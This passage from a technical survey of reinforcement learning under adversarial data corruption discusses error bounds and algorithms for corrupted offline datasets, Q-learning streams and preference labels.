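UWMSG scores higher than MSG in all twelve cases, averaging 2,213 against 1,084. Two HalfCheetah results account for just over half of the difference, and the scores vary widely between runs. In one case, MSG's score of 4,340 has a standard deviation of 3,959. Two methods from 2021, EDAC and SAC-N, average 630 and 607. They do about as well as UWMSG on HalfCheetah with random rewards, but fail almost completely in nearly all the other cases.

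UWMSG also had a tuning advantage, because its weighting strength was chosen from five values separately for each task and attack. More importantly, all four attacks corrupt randomly chosen tuples. The experiments therefore don't test the worst case behind the lower bound, where corruption is concentrated on rare state–action pairs, although the weights are designed to stop that attack. They do show that weighting helps 2023-era methods against widespread corruption, at levels where the theoretical bounds are vacuous.

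### Learning a transition model from corrupted data

*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) extends its method of planning with an estimated transition model to offline data. The adversary corrupts only the transitions, as in the online setting. The learner fits a model by maximum likelihood with uncertainty weights and keeps every model that fits the weighted data almost as well. It then selects the policy with the highest worst-case value over these models.

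With n episodes and good coverage, the corruption error for linear MDPs is of order dHC/n, and the paper's lower bound is dC/n. These resemble dζ/n, but C here is a much larger measure. It is the largest relative change in any next state's probability, summed over episodes at each step. If the adversary raises the probability of a rare state from 0.01 to 0.02 and lowers that of a common one from 0.99 to 0.98, the relative change is 1, while the L1 distance is 0.02. The adversary also cannot send the learner to a state that is impossible under the clean transitions.

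### More features than records

Bounds that grow with the number of features, d, are of little use when a neural network produces more features than the dataset has records. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) assumes that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and that the learner doesn't know which ones. The adversary may rewrite entire episodes, up to a fraction ε of them.

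With full coverage, robust sparse regression gives a corruption error of order H³s√ε/ξ, and d enters the bound only through a logarithm. Tran and colleagues convert the result of Zhang and colleagues to the same feature scaling and obtain H³ε√d/ξ. The sparse bound is smaller only if ε exceeds s²/d, which is 0.25% with s = 5 relevant features out of d = 10,000. For smaller ε, the bound of Zhang and colleagues has the lower corruption error, but its statistical error is too large to be useful unless the dataset is much larger than d. Tran and colleagues suspect that better regression methods could improve their bound's dependence on s.

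This does not contradict the lower bound of order dHε. In a finite MDP with one feature per state-action pair, ξ is at most 1/d, so the upper bound still depends on the dimension d through ξ.

Under partial coverage, value iteration subtracts a penalty at every state–action pair. Since the learner does not know which features are relevant, it has to use the largest penalty over all sets of 2s features, separately for each pair. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each active in 1% of records, and 2s = 4. Almost every record has at least four active features, so the worst set for that record nearly always contains four. Any fixed set of four has only 0.04 active features on average. Choosing the worst set anew for each pair therefore makes the squared penalty about a hundred times as large. In the example that Tran and colleagues analyse, features are active half of the time and the ratio is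 only 2, but dividing by a small regularisation constant makes the absolute difference large. Their argument shows that the standard proof does not work in this setting, but the algorithm might still succeed.

Their alternative is an actor–critic method. The actor proposes a policy, and the critic finds the value function, among those consistent with the data, that gives this policy the lowest value at the start of an episode. The actor then shifts probability toward the actions that the critic rates higher, and the process repeats. Because the policy is fixed before the critic evaluates it, only the estimate of its value at the start of an episode has to be pessimistic, and the learner needs no penalty at individual state–action pairs.

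The corruption error is then of order H³√(κsε) with an optimal regression method that is too slow for large problems, and H³√(κs)·ε^(1/4) with a faster one. At ε = 1%, the factor that depends on ε rises from 0.1 to 0.32 with the faster method. The statistical error also shrinks only as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Even with the faster regression, the critic has to search over sets of features, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that step in general.

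### Q-learning from one stream

Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state from a stream of experience. The learner follows a fixed behaviour policy, so, much as with a stored dataset, what it learns does not affect which data it gets next. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a factor γ. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (September 2025), each reward is corrupted with probability ε and a corrupted reward can have any size, but the transitions are uncorrupted.

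The algorithm stores every reward it has seen for each state–action pair. When it visits a pair, it uses half of the stored rewards to find cut-off values and averages those in the other half that lie between them. If this trimmed mean is still implausibly large, the algorithm replaces it with zero. It then performs the usual Q-learning update with this estimate in place of the latest reward. After T steps, the largest error in any estimated value is, without logarithms, of order

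σ̃ / (λ^(3/2)·(1−γ)^(5/2)·√T) + σ̃√ε / (λ(1−γ)),

where σ̃ bounds both the mean rewards and their standard deviation, and λ is the share of steps spent at the rarest pair. According to the paper, the bound remains nearly the same for one correlated stream, except that the 1/√T term also grows with the time the stream takes to forget its starting state.

The lower bound is σ√ε/(1−γ), where σ is the largest standard deviation of the rewards. The square root is unavoidable here because rewards need only have finite variance. Suppose a reward is 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the reward is instead always 0 and an adversary with ε = 1% inserts the tens, the learner sees the same data. The two means differ by 0.1, which is about σ√ε.

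The adversary can cause less error when rewards have lighter tails. If the k-th moment is finite, the same construction gives ε^(1−1/k), which approaches ε as k grows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a share ε of false rewards can hide a difference in means of only about ε. If clean rewards have no noise, the median recovers them exactly when most of each pair's records are genuine, so the corruption error is zero.

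The factor 1/λ is more doubtful. Each reward is corrupted independently with probability ε, so every pair has about the same share of false records and the adversary cannot concentrate on the rarest pair. The estimated mean rewards are therefore off by only order σ√ε everywhere, and 1/λ enters later, in the analysis of the updates. With λ = 1%, γ = 0.9, σ̃ = 1 and ε = 1%, it raises the upper bound on the corruption error to 100, while the lower bound is 1 and no value can exceed 10. A modified version of the algorithm works without bounds on the rewards, but it still needs λ and an upper bound on ε.

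### Corrupted preference labels

Systems that learn from human feedback often store comparisons instead of rewards. Each record contains two trajectories and a label showing which one a person preferred. The usual model treats the probability of preferring a trajectory as a logistic function of the difference in total reward between the two, so the learner must infer a reward function before it can look for a policy. An adversary can flip labels or alter the trajectories.

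In 2024, Mandal and colleagues studied offline learning from preference comparisons when a share ε of the comparisons is corrupted. Their algorithm fits the reward function with robust regression, keeps a set of plausible reward functions and looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable of them. When the data has full coverage, the error is close to linear in ε. Under weaker coverage conditions, it is of order √ε or ε^(1/4).

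The error's dependence on ε worsens in steps as the data cover fewer directions well. When the data cover every direction, robust regression can estimate the reward parameters directly, and the error stays nearly proportional to ε. But if some directions are rare, only the average squared error is of order ε, so the error is of order √ε, as with stored rewards.

The fourth root appears when the learner can use an offline algorithm only as a black box that returns how much reward is achievable under a candidate reward function. To find the least favourable candidate, the learner must estimate how this value changes between nearby candidates. If each returned value is off by √ε, comparing candidates a distance u apart gives an error of about √ε/u from the values and about u from the curvature in between. Choosing u = ε^(1/4) balances the two, and the total error is then also of order ε^(1/4).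 At ε = 1%, ignoring constants, the error is about 0.01 with full coverage, 0.1 with the square root and 0.32 with the fourth root. Under a somewhat stronger coverage condition, the offline algorithm can also return the direction of change, and the error stays of order √ε.

A March 2026 extension deals with the preferences of several agents. Its coverage requirement is stricter because the learner looks for an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. To check this, the learner needs data on what happens when one agent deviates, as well as data on the equilibrium. The deviation data may be the rare records that an adversary can rewrite using the least of its corruption budget.
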